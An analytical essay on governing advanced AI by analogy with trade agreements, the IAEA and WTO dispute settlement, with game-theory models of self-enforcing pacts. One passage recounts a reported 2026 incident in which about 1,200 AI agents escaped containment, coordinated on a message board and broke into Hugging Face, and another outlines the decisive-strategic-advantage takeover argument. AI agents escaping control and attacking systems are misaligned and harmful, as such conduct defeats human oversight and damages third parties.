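# Trade agreements, alliances and resource-sharing as models for governing advanced AI

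## The arrangements compared, and what an analogy must show

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules, agreements and institutions through which states try to manage a technology that none of them controls alone. Much of it has only been proposed, and the people drafting it borrow from older forms of cooperation, such as trade agreements, export controls, alliances, arms control treaties, vaccine funds and jointly owned laboratories. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue by analogy with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü once led the agency that oversees the ban on chemical weapons.

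*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) argues that the debate over an American proposal for a channel to report AI incidents to China has used the wrong precedent. Yang says people were judging the proposal against the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states, sit in known places and have a chain of command above them, but Yang writes that most AI risk does not share these features.

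Both essays rely on historical analogy. Judging them requires knowing something about what AI consists of and why the older arrangements worked when they did.

### The ingredients of advanced AI, and who holds them

Advanced AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains such systems, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States. Training means running enormous quantities of text, code and images through a program that adjusts billions of numbers to improve its predictions. The final numbers, called model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training.

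To produce that file, a developer needs data, staff and, above all, compute. The staff come from a fairly small pool of researchers and engineers whose know-how is only partly written down. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 and now equals 17.1 million H100s, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the total, and a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips inside American data centres.

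In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, Haag (2025) reports that the United States had 74 per cent of high-end AI compute as of July 2025, China 14 per cent and the European Union 4.8 per cent. These figures warrant some caution because the underlying sample covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. Haag also calls the Chinese numbers unreliable, because China largely conceals both its domestic build-up and its ways around American export controls.

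A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* starts from customs records instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two methods are quite different, but both put the US share at nearly three-quarters. Their figures for China are further apart, and smuggling is one reason to treat them with caution. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median estimate would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes a current share of about 5 per cent for Europe as a whole, a wider area than the EU.

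These shares also become outdated quickly. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold each year, more than two-thirds of the compute in place at any moment will be less than a year old. Electricity supply could shift the balance too. Haag notes that China added 429 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over 15 times as much as the United States.

The location, ownership and use of AI compute are separate matters, and a treaty that regulates one may miss the others. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI adds that most frontier developers rent the chips they use. Customers can reach many of the big clusters through cloud services, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a cluster's location does not determine who is using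 it. A developer in one country can rent machines in a second country from a company based in a third.

Risks also cross borders because models are used outside the countries that develop them. Yang reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, and to about two-thirds in the countries that OpenRouter groups as the Global South. A flaw in a popular model can therefore affect users in many countries at once.

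Some AI systems, called agents, also act on their own, carrying out tasks on computers without step-by-step instruction. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* article), Trager (2026) recounts how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their containment in 2026. They set up a message board to plan an attack on Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models, and some of them broke in. The country where the target's servers stood made no difference at any step.

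The last channel is rivalry. Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, thinks the United States and China each believe they must move faster than the other, and a government that believes this will hesitate to impose any precaution that would slow it down.

### Six kinds of arrangement and the problems they solve

In a **trade agreement**, states lower barriers to one another's goods and services on stated terms. Each government would like open markets abroad and protection for its own producers at home, but if they all protect their producers, they all end up poorer. The agreement lets each government open its market knowing that the others are doing the same.

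An **alliance** is a promise of mutual help, usually military, against an outside threat. It lets a state deter an enemy it is too weak to deter alone, but it creates a new problem because members must keep the promise when doing so is most dangerous.

A **coalition** is a looser group of states that act together for some purpose without pledging to defend each other. The kind that matters most for AI is the supplier coalition, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which producing states agree to withhold a technology from certain buyers. Supplier coalitions are vulnerable to undercutting, because a buyer refused by one seller can go to another.

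**Arms control** means that rivals accept limits on weapons they would otherwise build against each other. They can do this without trusting or liking one another, as long as each prefers mutual restraint to a race and can tell that the other is not racing in secret.

**Benefit-sharing** gives states without a technology some of its gains or some access to it. Sometimes the motive is fairness, as with Gavi, the fund that brings vaccines to poor countries. Benefit-sharing can also be part of a bargain, because a state that gives up building something dangerous will ask what it gets in return.

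In a **joint project**, several states pay for and own one facility, such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. This solves the problem of a cost too large for any one member. Bolder versions are also meant to end a race by having the competitors work together.

Real proposals combine these arrangements. O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" plan, named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have member states regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and jointly restrict the supply of key inputs to non-members. The second element is benefit-sharing and the third is a supplier coalition. They can fail in different ways, so evidence that export controls hold doesn't show whether shared benefits would persuade any state to join.

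### What a state can withhold, and why agreements have to enforce themselves

Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others, and *excludable* if its holder can keep others from using it. A chip is both, because only one developer can train on it at a time and its owner can deny others access. Model weights are non-rival, since copying them takes nothing away from the original, and they are excludable only until the developer or a thief publishes them. Safety from a global catastrophe is neither rival nor excludable. States benefit from it even if they contribute nothing, so they contribute too little.

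Only an excludable good can serve as a reward or a threat in a bargain. For AI, it also matters a great deal whether the supplier can withdraw the good after providing it. A government can cut off remote access to a model, but once it hands over the weights, it has no further hold on the recipient.

This matters more between states than between firms because no police force can compel states to keep their agreements. A treaty may create a court, but the court has no army to enforce its rulings. So agreements that last tend to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party complies because it would be worse off if it didn't.

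A small calculation shows what that takes. The numbers are invented. Suppose an agreement is worth C = 3 a year to each party. A cheat gets T = 5 a year until the others notice, and P = 1 a year from then on, because they stop cooperating. Let δ be the weight a party puts on next year relative to this one, say 0.9, and let k be the number of years a breach goes unnoticed. Keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as

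T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ ≤ C.

With these numbers the agreement holds if the others notice within six years. At seven, cheating pays.

A government that thinks the race will soon be over cares less about later years. If δ falls to 0.5 as a result, even discovery after a single year only just deters it from cheating. If instead the cheat keeps most of what it gained, so that it gets 4 a year even after the others stop cooperating, it does better by cheating however fast they catch it. So an agreement that is stable for tariffs can be worthless for a technology in which a short lead might become permanent.

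### What an argument by analogy claims

Saying that AI is like nuclear weapons does not by itself show how AI should be governed. An argument by analogy has four parts: the source case, meaning the historical arrangement from which the lesson comes; the mechanism that produced the result in that case, such as inspection or the threat of lost trade; the conditions that mechanism needed; and the claim that those conditions hold for AI. Most of the disagreement should be about that claim, but in practice people argue about whether the two technologies resemble each other.

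Resemblance is mostly beside the point. Wheat and steel have little in common, and the same trade rules work for both because a tariff on either is visible and a trading partner can answer it. The calculation above suggests four conditions to look for:

1. The other parties can see a breach.
2. They can see it in time, before the cheat has gained enough to make cheating worthwhile.
3. They can answer it, with something that hurts the cheat and that they are actually willing to do.
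4. They can undo it, so that the cheat does not simply keep the winnings.

An arrangement can work despite weakness in one of these conditions if the others are strong. For example, slow detection is tolerable when the harm is easy to reverse. When the harm is irreversible, violations have to be detected early and the threatened response has to be credible in advance, because punishment afterwards cannot undo the harm. Meeting all the conditions is still not enough, because states also have to want the agreement, and monitoring cannot make them want it.

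### The method applied: "an IAEA for AI"

The most popular analogy is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to bombs. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar agency for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

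One test of an analogy is whether the parties can detect a breach. Nuclear material is physical, scarce and radioactive. Software is none of these, so the proposals that take the problem seriously count chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports two careful attempts to address it. Baker, who studied verification in nuclear treaties, thinks verifying AI agreements could be made no harder than what inspectors have managed before, if negotiators concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on hardware, but they point out that chips give off no radiation and that released model weights have no real nuclear parallel. Present methods are imprecise, judging by the smuggling estimate, whose upper end is more than five times its lower end. That range is too wide to justify accusing anyone of a breach, but the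 estimate comes from outsiders reading trade data, and an inspectorate with legal access should do much better.

The nuclear precedent is discouraging on timing. *International AI Institutions* (2023), a review by Maas and Villalobos, collects the dates from earlier critics. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and got its stronger verification powers in 1997. The process took forty years, even though the basic physics of the technology had hardly changed. An agency for AI could copy the procedures instead of developing them again, but it would still face the political difficulties. Drexel and Depp, whom the review cites, expect such intrusive oversight to be prohibitively hard to negotiate even if the technical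 side works.

The IAEA's trouble with enforcement is one of the most common criticisms that Hatz found. An inspectorate reports breaches, but states have to act on them. The inspectorate's strength depends on the treaties around it and on what members gain by staying in.

The analogy is weakest on the fourth condition. Inspectors can seal a plant or ship uranium out of a country, but nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it.

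So the slogan covers a fairly promising claim, that states could monitor large concentrations of chips, and a bad one, that they could control finished models in the same way. An institution may also use more than one mechanism. Stewart, a critic of the inspection model, thinks the IAEA's advisory missions offer a better lesson. In these missions, outside experts assess whether a country's regulators are ready for a nuclear programme. They do much less than inspections, but they also depend much less on the four conditions, because nobody has to catch a cheat.

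### What the reviews of this literature found

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She searched two large citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work, combining terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" with "artificial intelligence". She then followed up reference lists. The works fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

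Her main finding is that authors use the analogy for several purposes that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. One is to borrow concepts, for instance from deterrence theory. Another is to draw warnings from history. Ord studied how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and concluded that nobody should postpone AI safety work in the hope of a secret head start. A third is to widen the range of proposals that people will discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a window in which governments seriously considered international control of atomic energy, an idea that would have sounded naive before and did again soon after.

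This is a useful correction to the critics who think that listing differences ends the matter. But the review's selection method biases its result. Hatz left out works that make no recommendation for AI, and works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. A work that considered the nuclear record and briefly concluded that it had nothing to teach would probably not be among the 43. The review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use the analogy but weak evidence of whether the lessons are right. An analogy also needs less support to serve as a source of ideas than to justify copying an institution, and the works are mostly sceptical about copying. Many conclude that directly replicating any single body would be a mistake.

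In a broader survey, *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos sort proposals for new international AI bodies into seven models. They cover 35 commonly cited source cases, another 24 that they think deserve more attention, and 49 proposals for AI.

| Model | Source cases often cited | A criticism or worry the review records |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Almost two decades of joint assessments came before that panel; AI has no such groundwork |
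| Political consensus and norm-setting | OECD, G7, G20 | Broad membership tends to produce lowest-common-denominator agreement |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | World Trade Organization, International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards may not keep up with the technology |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA, arms control treaties | Safeguards for nuclear material do not carry over to AI systems |
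| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A response may come too late once a dangerous system is in use |
| International joint research | CERN, International Space Station | The project could draw safety researchers away from frontier developers |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Sharing may spread a dangerous technology |

The table lists the models people have proposed, but it does not show which ones work. The review did not always assess effectiveness, which it names first among the questions for further research. It also warns that proposals modelled on bodies founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed since. States now tend to stretch existing institutions, and the United States tends to prefer non-binding deals over treaties. The review deliberately excludes treaties that create no organisation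 and rely only on reciprocal behaviour, which is a fairly large omission when considering a bargain between two rivals.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines whether AI should be governed by one central body or many. It compares trade, where one organisation dominates, with the environment, where hundreds of agreements overlap. Centralisation gives an institution power. The World Trade Organization's rules carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. When governance is fragmented, agreements can work against each other. For years the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and nobody had the authority to reconcile protecting the ozone layer with limiting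 climate change.

Slowness is one argument against a central body. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to reach 38 per cent, though it also covered services, farm goods and patents, so the number of parties is not the whole explanation. There is also a trade-off between how many countries join and how much they commit to. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

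Cihon and colleagues observe that central regimes for new technologies are hard to build when a few states hold clearly unequal stakes, or when companies know much more than governments. One country has three-quarters of compute and five firms hold most of the world's total, so AI has both problems, probably to a greater degree than in 2020. They favour neither side in general. A well-designed central body could help and a badly designed one could block something better, so they recommend watching whether the existing patchwork organises itself. That advice was reasonable in 2020, but it assumes there is time to watch.

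### Objections to arguing from history

The oldest complaint about historical analogies is that leaders decide first and find the precedent afterwards. In AI policy, people who want to race can cite the Manhattan Project, those who want inspections can cite the IAEA, and those who want to pool research can cite CERN. These precedents come from the nuclear age alone. Since one period can be used to support all three policies, people presumably choose among them for other reasons.

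Neustadt and May (1986), in *Thinking in Time*, examined decades of American decisions and found officials using loose analogies for advocacy, for analysis or for both at once. In 1976, for example, the memory of the 1918 influenza pandemic helped push the US government into vaccinating some 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, disputed the cynical view that analogies are only decoration. He argued from the records of the 1965 decision to send American troops to Vietnam that analogies, above all the one with the Korean War, shaped what officials chose. But the officials picked them for surface likeness and clung to them after colleagues had pointed out the differences. If anything, this is a worse problem than cynicism, because people who sincerely believe a bad analogy don't know that it needs checking.

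Neustadt and May recommended writing down the likenesses and differences before arguing from either. Deciding in advance what conditions an analogy must meet goes further. It will not stop a determined advocate, but it makes it harder to praise the IAEA for its inspections while ignoring the forty years.

A second objection is that people draw lessons from institutions they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that survived. Nearly all the common source cases in *International AI Institutions* are bodies or programmes that exist today or finished their work. The few exceptions include the never-built international authority for atomic energy and some early plans to regulate military aviation. If ten inspectorates started out and one lasted, anyone who studies only the survivor will credit its design with a success that may owe more to luck or to a patron. Writers on nuclear governance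 avoid this problem better than most, since they often study the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international ownership of atomic energy. But there was only one nuclear age, as Zaidi and Dafoe concede, so nobody can test how a different treaty would have worked.

People who try to design AI governance from scratch still rely on precedents. If they assume that states will report honestly, or that firms will obey a licensing body, they got the assumption from some earlier case without saying which. In climate policy, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 took its targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, which had taken them from a convention on air pollution, and Cihon and colleagues find the same approach in most countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement. Targets and timetables worked for the ozone layer, where a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes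 were within reach. Fossil fuels met neither condition, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. The use of a design in an earlier case is not evidence that it fits a new one, but naming the earlier case lets others check.

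## Reciprocity and retaliation in trade agreements

Trade agreements provide the longest record of governments keeping economic promises to each other without a police force to enforce them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) dates from 1947, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which absorbed it in 1995, now has 166 members. Both rest on reciprocity, which means that a government gives a concession in return for one and withdraws it if the other side breaks its promise.

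The WTO added something like a court, and some people working on AI would like to copy it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Chinese and British researchers, presents the WTO's "binding arbitration" as a guide for settling disputes over AI. When the paper appeared in November 2025, the WTO had been unable to guarantee a binding ruling for almost six years. Trade under WTO rules had continued anyway, which raises the question of how much it depended on the court.

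### How states exchange tariff cuts

A tariff is a tax on imports. Buyers at home pay most of it, but if the importing country is large, foreign producers pay some too. Suppose a large country puts a 10 per cent tariff on steel. It buys less foreign steel, so foreign mills cut their prices by perhaps 4 per cent to keep its business, which shifts part of the tax onto them. Every large country therefore has a reason to impose tariffs, but if they all do, they cancel out each other's gains and trade less.

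Bagwell and Staiger argue in *Reciprocal Trade Liberalization* that the central purpose of a reciprocal trade agreement is to stop this cost-shifting. Domestic politics explains much about which tariffs governments choose but, in their view, not why governments need a treaty. The theory also explains why negotiators call a cut in their own tariffs a "concession", which puzzles many economists because cheaper imports benefit the country that buys them. A large country that cuts its tariffs alone pushes up the world price of what it imports. If two countries cut together, so that each one's imports and exports grow by the same amount, world prices don't change and neither country loses in this way.

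Each government publishes a schedule with the highest tariff it may charge on each product. Negotiators trade cuts in these ceilings, called bindings, and the other members also get the lower rates under the rule of non-discrimination. A government can raise a bound tariff later if it offers compensation. If talks on compensation fail, the countries that lose sales may withdraw concessions of roughly equal value. Average tariffs were about 22 per cent in 1947 and had fallen below 5 per cent in the industrial countries by the end of the century.

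The WTO has recently tried to estimate what the system is worth, using simulations reported in Mail & Guardian's *WTO caught between flexibility and predictability, says chief economist* (2026). In these simulations, global output would fall by 5.1 per cent and exports by 18.6 per cent if the world split into rival blocs. If a web of separate trade deals replaced the WTO, output would fall by 6.9 per cent. The WTO has an obvious interest in large estimates, and its chief economist is Staiger, whose theory is discussed above. But even half those losses would be large, which matters because retaliation depends on the other side having something to lose.

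Tariffs also suit this kind of bargain. The rate is public, customs officers collect the tariff at the border, and a foreign exporter notices an illegal increase on its next shipment.

### A dispute, step by step

Brazil's current case against the United States shows how a complaint proceeds. In July 2026 the US government put an extra 25 per cent tariff on most Brazilian goods under a 1974 law that lets it punish foreign practices it considers unfair. The tariff followed an investigation into Brazilian policies on digital payments, ethanol, deforestation and other matters. A second investigation, into forced labour, led to another 12.5 per cent. Brazil filed its complaint five days after the first tariff took effect, according to Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* (2026).

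A case begins with consultation, and the two sides have 60 days to settle. Folha de Pernambuco's *Tarifaço* describes the 105-minute meeting in Geneva, where the Brazilians asked the Americans 48 questions. The meeting settled nothing, and Brazil then asked for a panel of three independent experts, who decide whether the measure breaks the rules.

The United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on 24 November, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A defendant can do that only once. When Brazil asks again, which it may do on 17 December, the panel will go ahead unless every member, including Brazil, opposes it. This rule, called reverse consensus, was the main change of 1995. Under the old GATT, a government could block the panel that was to judge it or, failing that, the panel's report.

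A panel should finish within six to nine months, though many have taken longer. Either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal that could uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal interpretations, as Murrill explained to the US Congress in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. The tribunal had 90 days to decide an appeal. Members then adopt the ruling, again by reverse consensus.

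The loser gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply, usually no more than 15 months. If it doesn't comply and the two sides can't agree on compensation, the winner may ask WTO members for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators set the amount if the loser contests it. By spring 2026, Indonesia had reached this stage in a dispute with the EU, which formally objected (EEAS, *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting*, 2026). The EU has obtained permission to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives (SUFE, *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*).

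The legal deadlines for all these steps add up to about two and a half years.

### Why the penalty is mild

WTO law limits retaliation in two ways. A member that wins a dispute can retaliate only up to the value of the trade it is losing, so there are no punitive damages. It can also count only losses that continue after the deadline for compliance, so it receives no compensation for earlier losses.

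In March 2002 President Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the EU's threat to put tariffs on some $2.2 billion of American goods led Bush to lift them within weeks, in December. But American steelmakers had already enjoyed 21 months of illegal protection, and neither they nor their government had to give anything back.

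Governments had good reason to want limits on retaliation. Each expects to be the defendant sometimes, and a limit keeps a dispute over steel from growing into a much wider one. Retaliation is also expensive for the country that uses it, because its own consumers pay the higher tariffs.

Another reason to limit retaliation is that governments can't directly observe the political pressure on each other. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (2005) study agreements in which each government privately learns how much pressure it faces at home, and in which promises last only if they are self-enforcing. They use this setting to explain tariff ceilings and the GATT's escape clause, which lets a government temporarily protect an industry from a surge of imports. A government under heavy pressure can use the clause and stay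 in the agreement. If every lapse brought the harshest possible punishment, a temporary rise in pressure could end an agreement that both sides wanted to keep.

A mild penalty also lets a rich country pay to keep breaking the rules. After Brazil won a long case over American cotton subsidies, the United States began paying Brazilian growers about $147 million a year in 2010 to hold off retaliation. It settled the dispute in 2014 with a final $300 million and some changes to its programmes. This is tolerable for cotton because the harm is mostly financial, and money can make up for it.

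### Compliance with and without a court

Robert Hudec studied the complaints that governments brought under GATT between 1948 and 1989. In close to nine out of ten valid ones, the complainant got at least part of what it wanted, even though the accused state could have blocked the proceedings. In 2007 Bruce Wilson, then head of the WTO's legal division, reviewed the first twelve years of WTO dispute settlement. Panels had found a violation in about 90 per cent of the reports that members adopted. Nearly all the losing members had promised to comply, and most had already done so.

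Both figures probably overstate how well the system works. Governments bring cases they expect to win against countries they expect to give way, Hudec counted partial satisfaction as success, and Wilson was judging his own employer. The two periods look surprisingly similar, with compliance already high when the loser could veto the ruling.

Since December 2019 the losing party in a WTO dispute has again been able to veto the ruling. The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI), recounts how the members' terms expired one after another while the United States refused to agree to successors. One member was left by December 2019, and none by the end of 2020. Inside U.S. Trade's *DSB chair* reported just before the shutdown that 14 appeals were pending and that ten would probably be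 left unresolved.

The United States complains that the tribunal invented rights and obligations that members had never negotiated, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, made the proposal to start filling the seats for the 102nd time, and the United States refused, as it had every time before.

WTO members do not adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) explains. A government that loses can therefore block the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Diplomats call this "appealing into the void". The WTO's legal director counts 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States made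 one of them in February 2026, after a panel ruled on its green-energy tax credits. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that at the same meeting the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time.

Lester, in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, concludes that WTO obligations have become extremely difficult to enforce through complaints. More recent figures are a little less bleak. *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO release reprinted by EIN Presswire, reports that over two years members brought 22 new disputes, adopted five unappealed panel reports, and settled another eight cases themselves.

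Some WTO members have also created a substitute for the Appellate Body. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* reports that nineteen of them promised in April 2020 to take appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitration. According to the Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, the scheme now has 62 members, which account for 60.4 per cent of world trade. They include China, the EU and Japan, but not the United States. The arbitrators have decided only two appeals, but the WTO's director-general thinks this is the wrong measure of the scheme, since members mainly join to promise that they won't block rulings by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body.

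Ossa (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the whole record in *The Multilateral Trading System*, arguing that reciprocity and binding commitments still anchor world trade, though dispute settlement has weakened. That seems right, and it suggests that the court was useful but the system did not depend on it. Most governments keep their tariff promises because they want the others to keep theirs. The Brazilian case shows the limit of this incentive, because a smaller partner can win every legal argument and still change nothing if the largest importer decides that a breach is worth the consequences.

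An AI agreement could not easily copy the substitute. Its sixty-two members can do without the United States because they have plenty of trade with each other to protect. A pact to slow AI development that excluded the United States would leave out nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute.

Countries can also be deeply dissatisfied with a trade agreement even when compliance is high. UBS Center's *Reforming WTO rules* (2026) argues that China has, by most accounts, largely kept to the formal rules, and that the conflict over its state-driven economy comes from how the rules were designed. A treaty that capped the chips in a training run could have the same problem, because a state could respect the cap and still advance quickly with better algorithms.

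### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the standard model behind the opening calculation, two governments each decide every year whether to comply or cheat. As before, T is a government's payoff in a year when it alone cheats, and P is its payoff in a year when both cheat. R, called C earlier, is its payoff in a year when both comply. T is larger than R, R is larger than P, and a government that complies while the other cheats gets less than P.

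If two governments play only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. So both cheat and get P, the payoff when both cheat, although both would prefer R, the payoff when both cooperate. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If they play every year with no known final year, a government that cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later.

Let d be the weight on next year, written δ before. Suppose each government complies until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats. Complying forever is worth

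R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

Cheating now brings T once and P in every later year, which is worth

T + dP/(1 − d).

Complying is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and solving for d gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a government gains this year by cheating, and the denominator is how far its income then falls once the other side retaliates. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, so the agreement holds if both governments value next year at least half as much as this one. Nearly any government would meet that condition in trade.

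For cheating that stays hidden for k years, the earlier condition, solved for d, is

d ≥ [(T − R)/(T − P)]^(1/k).

For k = 4 the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.84.

Now suppose that a single year of cheating has some probability q of winning a permanent lead, so that the cheat goes on getting T forever whatever the other side does. With probability 1 − q the lead fails and the cheat gets P from then on. The loss from being caught now arrives only some of the time, and the threshold becomes

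d ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − q)(T − P)].

| Chance that one year of cheating wins a permanent lead | Lowest d at which complying pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or more | none below 1 |

At even odds, the agreement fails for any government that values next year even slightly less than this one. Greater patience doesn't prevent this, because a more patient government also places more value on a permanent prize.

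The model makes agreements look easier to sustain by assuming that cheating ends all cooperation permanently. WTO retaliation is much weaker than that. If retaliation only cuts the cheat's payoff to 2 a year instead of 1, the basic threshold rises to 0.67. Governments also may not cooperate even when the condition holds. If each expects the other to cheat every year, its best reply is to cheat every year too, and both can keep cheating indefinitely.

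### An agreement on the pace of AI development

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit how fast they develop advanced AI, for instance by capping the compute used in any one training run.

The United States and China would first have to agree on what counts as an equal concession. Trade negotiators can compare volumes of imports and exports, but AI negotiators have no similar measure. If both sides cut AI compute by a fifth, the United States keeps its lead, which China may refuse to accept. A common ceiling would require far larger cuts from the side with more chips. The agreement would also have to change as the technology did. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance* (Liu and Lin, 2020), a study of how AI strains WTO law, recommends adaptable rules over specific ones. Adaptable rules are risky in a pact between rivals, since neither side can enforce a vague promise.

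The WTO's procedure is also slow compared with the growth of AI compute. At the rate Stanford HAI estimates, the world's AI compute multiplies about twentyfold in the two and a half years between a complaint and retaliation. A faster court would help, but probably not enough. An AI agreement would need to let a party respond on its own authority within weeks, but that would bring back the risk of escalation over a misunderstanding, which the WTO's slow procedure is meant to prevent.

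It is also hard to choose a response to cheating. A government that signed because it thought racing was dangerous would endanger itself by resuming the race, so the other side might doubt its threat to do so. It could instead impose tariffs or cut off supplies, as WTO members sometimes retaliate in a different sector from the one in dispute. Someone would then have to decide what value of trade is equivalent to, for example, a three-month lead in AI. Trade retaliation also doesn't make up for past violations, so the cheater would keep the lead it already had.

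The numbers in the model stand for what governments believe, and AI may change them in ways that help or hinder an agreement. If a government thinks an unrestrained race could end in disaster, so that P is −5 instead of 1, the basic threshold falls to 0.2, and compliance remains possible until the chance of a permanent lead reaches 80 per cent. If it also thinks that a hurried winner might lose control of its own system, T falls as well. Once T is below R, cheating is no longer tempting, and each side only needs to be confident that the other sees it the same way. Much of the argument about whether a pact is feasible is therefore about how dangerous the technology is.

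Negotiators can also divide an agreement into small steps. If a party that cheats at one step gets only 3.5 instead of 5, the threshold is again 0.2. The GATT grew this way, through eight rounds of talks over almost half a century. AI negotiators would need much shorter rounds, and the method fails if a single step is enough to win.

More openness between rivals isn't always safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. The danger in this race can grow as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, roughly because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. The model is very stylised, but it suggests that inspectors should report whether a party is keeping to the limit and reveal as little as possible about who is ahead.

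### Could a lead be permanent?

The whole calculation depends on q, and people disagree about it more than about anything else in the model. The case for a high value goes back at least to Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build a machine far more capable than humans might gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. In the usual argument, a developer with better AI uses it to do AI research, so its lead grows until the developer can stop its rivals from catching up, for example by sabotaging their computers.

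The reply is that rivals do catch up. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, which had not gained control of the world during its monopoly. The gaps in AI have been shorter. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model of comparable ability, including its weights. Knowledge spreads when researchers change jobs, papers circulate and spies steal files, and a developer can also train its own model on the answers of a rival's.

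In the model, a lead that lasts n years and then disappears has the same effect as n years of undetected cheating, so the reply doesn't depend on a lead being short. The earlier limits still apply, which are six years for a government with d at 0.9 and one year for a government with d at 0.5.

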